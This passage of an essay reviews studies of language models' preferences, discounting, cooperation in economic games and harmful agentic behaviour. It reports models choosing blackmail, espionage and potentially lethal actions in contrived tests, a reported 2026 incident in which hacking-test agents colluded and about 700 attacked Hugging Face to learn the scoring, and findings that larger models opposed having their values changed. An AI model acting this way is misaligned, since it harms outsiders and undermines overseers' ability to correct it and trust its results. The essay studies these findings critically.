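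But an AI may be able to correct its mistakes. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. They point out that this is often impractical in the real world, where an agent can't undo its actions and try again. They also chose tasks for which they thought the training objective was about right. They worry that systematic error will dominate as models improve if developers specify the objective badly, as in the case of the paperclip maximiser.

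### Do models care about the future and avoid risk?

Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models value delayed rewards by offering them a choice between $1,000 now and various amounts delayed by one to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, and such curves fitted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The researchers see this as a sign that the models place considerable weight on the future, because hyperbolic discounting gives distant rewards more weight than exponential discounting does.

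However, hyperbolic discounting is also the pattern that let a trader profit by buying a ticket from an agent and selling it back. If we take the answers literally, larger models have fewer circular preferences at any one time but are more likely to change their plans as a reward approaches, which would be a problem for the move from step 1 to step 2. But the models may just have learned to answer as humans do, since humans also tend to discount hyperbolically and the models were trained on their writing. The experiment also didn't check whether a model that chose to wait would switch to the earlier payment when it came due.

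Caution is harder to test. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes a test of whether models' choices between gambles satisfy the four axioms of expected utility. But a model that passed would not necessarily be cautious, because the maximiser that stakes everything and the square-root agent both satisfy the axioms.

*Utility Engineering* found that a model's utility often rose with the logarithm of the number of lives or other goods in an outcome. An agent with logarithmic utility would rather save 10 people for certain than toss a coin to save either 90 people or one, even though the toss would save 45.5 on average. This suggests some caution about lives, but the evidence is indirect, because the study inferred the curve from choices between outcomes and did not offer the model this gamble. A model that is cautious about saving strangers might still gamble to gain power for itself.

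### How models value people and themselves

Mazeika and colleagues used the same curves to calculate how many lives in one country a model would exchange for a life in another. Suppose a model assigns a utility of 2.3 to saving one person in Japan and a utility of ln N to saving N people in the United States. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, the model values ten American lives as much as one Japanese life. The researchers found roughly this exchange rate for GPT-4o. They also found that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AIs above that of certain humans.

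If these results reflect GPT-4o's values, it is not impartial among humans or between humans and AIs. It was also one of the more consistent models in the study, so it would be a much milder example of the same problem as Caligula. The researchers note that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people more than another's when asked directly.

But the exchange rates depend heavily on the form of the question. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared ratings of the same countries on two scales. The ratings formed a clear hierarchy on the scale without a neutral option but were much more uniform on the scale with one. A very slight tendency can look like a firm preference when a model has no option to rate people's lives as equally valuable.

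Asking each question in both orders creates another ambiguity. A model that always chooses whichever option comes first will choose each option half the time, so the method will treat the two options as equally valuable to the model. But the model may have ignored the number of lives, or it may have used its answer to express indifference. An exchange rate is more informative when the model's choices change steadily with the number of lives than when they depend mainly on which option comes first.

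Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether such preferences affect anything a model does. They first measured how seven newer models ranked outcomes such as lives saved in different countries, and the models' choices were again very consistent. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would supposedly fund a particular outcome. For each task, they compared a model's work for an outcome it ranked highly with its work for one it ranked low. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome it was for.

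Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because work they produced when explicitly told to try hard beat work produced without that instruction 76.8% of the time. The prizes did have some effect, since work done for a harmful prize, such as a cause that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, won only 40.5% of the time against work done with no prize.

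The models may have doubted that the sponsor existed, so the experiment doesn't prove that they have no goals. But it makes the exchange rates less alarming, because the models apparently don't work harder to bring about the outcomes they prefer, even though they can rank outcomes consistently. This also weakens the evidence for step 1, because the argument depends on agents acting consistently.

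### Does more reasoning make models less generous?

In games, models can act on their preferences. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used several, including the public goods game, which works like a prisoner's dilemma for a group. Four players each decide whether to keep their money or contribute it to a shared fund. The fund doubles, and all four players split it equally. If each player starts with 100 and everyone contributes, each ends up with 200. If only three contribute, they end up with 150 each, and the fourth ends up with 250.

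Li and Shirado compared models from four companies with versions designed to reason at length before answering. Each model played each game 100 times. The table shows how many times it cooperated.

| Models without and with reasoning | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 and 20 | 95 and 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100 and 2 | 96 and 3 |
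| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 99 and 93 | 100 and 96 |

Other differences in training might contribute to the reasoning versions' lower generosity, but reasoning also reduced cooperation within a single model. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o reason in 15 steps, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. GPT-4o chose the steps, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. The size of the effect varies between models, and Claude's results suggest that training can preserve cooperation in a model that reasons.

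A selfish player does best in a single round by keeping the money, so these results don't show that the reasoning models made a mistake. Li and Shirado therefore had groups of four play ten rounds, telling the models only that future interactions were uncertain. Groups of only GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 took advantage of GPT-4o's contributions and earned more than GPT-4o. GPT-4o then contributed less and less, while o1 contributed somewhat more.

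The 2026 essay on cooperation and superintelligence named this kind of finding as evidence against its view. The reasoning models in these games didn't predict the consequences of defecting well enough to avoid low earnings. They also tended to do less than non-reasoning models to enforce cooperation. When a model could pay to punish someone who had treated a third player unfairly, GPT-4o did so 98% of the time and o1 did so 59% of the time, though the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished more than their non-reasoning versions in this game.

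Still, the models in the study are now fairly old, and writing out more steps is only one way to be more intelligent. A better reasoner might notice that free-riding would make its partners stop contributing. Repeating the games with newer models would show whether greater foresight reverses the drop in cooperation seen with a little reasoning, provided that the models didn't recognise the games from textbooks.

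### When models harm outsiders

Some of the survey evidence about harm is reassuring. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models generally ranked outcomes low if they involved an AI gaining power by force, although some capable models were exceptions. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, which resembles Bostrom's prediction that agents will protect their goals. Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean the models actively resist such changes, and the results about incentives are another reason not to assume they would.

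Experiments that give models a chance to cause harm are more worrying. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 post reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic described tests in which models acted with some autonomy inside imaginary companies and met obstacles to their goals. In one scenario, a model could use blackmail to prevent an imminent event. Models from every major developer tested took harmful actions at least some of the time, including blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could have led to someone's death. The models' written reasoning showed that they had chosen these actions deliberately.

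The scenarios can be criticised as contrived, because the researchers supplied the goal, the obstacle and the opportunity to cause harm. A model might have treated the situation as a story in which blackmail was the expected next step. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. We therefore can't use the tests to estimate how often an AI in an ordinary office would blackmail someone. But they show that training had not made these models reliably refuse to cause serious harm, as people would need an AI to do if it had a real opportunity to take power.

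METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a later incident, in July 2026, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills cooperated without permission. About 700 of them joined an attack on a real outside company, Hugging Face. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and the attack's main purpose seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

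This fits Hendrycks's prediction that AIs might cooperate with one another but not with outsiders. The agents apparently had nothing against Hugging Face and attacked it because doing so seemed useful, much as Omohundro's chess robot would rob a bank. The incident also weakens the hope that AIs will be too erratic to pursue a harmful plan. Individual agents may make random mistakes, but a large group can divide the work and carry on when some fail.

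The incident shows that AIs can make sacrifices for one another while disregarding everyone else. An observer who saw only how the agents treated one another might have thought they were becoming more ethical. The incident does not show that any group of AIs would do the same, because these agents were already trying to hack something and many of them wanted the same result.

### What training can tell us about selection

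Current AI systems got most of their habits from human text and from developers' training, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about agents that have survived long competition. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models get larger. They suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. If so, the similarity doesn't show that competition leads capable agents towards particular values, because shared text could produce it whether or not those values help an agent survive.

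Developers can also change a model's values much faster than competition would. In another experiment, Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6%. If developers can change preferences this easily, future AIs' values may depend mostly on what developers choose to train, at least while they remain in control. Competition would then act on the developers, by rewarding some of their choices and punishing others.

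Present models can still provide evidence against general claims. A model can become better at solving problems without becoming more generous, and a model can have consistent preferences without working to satisfy them. But this doesn't show that these combinations would last, because a model that loses a public goods game isn't eliminated as the ruined gambler is, and developers keep or replace models for reasons that have little to do with such games.

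Li and Shirado's results illustrate why longer selection could favour either free-riders or cooperators, depending on the method of selection. Suppose someone kept running their games and copied the players that earned the most within each mixed group. The free-riding o1 players would spread, because they earned more than the GPT-4o players beside them. If someone started with the same players but copied whole groups according to their total earnings, the groups made up of cooperative GPT-4o players would spread.

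Researchers could run such experiments over many generations, let agents keep their winnings, and remove the ones that went broke. They could also include people, or programs that stand in for people, and gradually take away their power to punish the agents. If the agents still treated them well once that power was gone, that would be better evidence for the optimistic argument than any survey of models' preferences.
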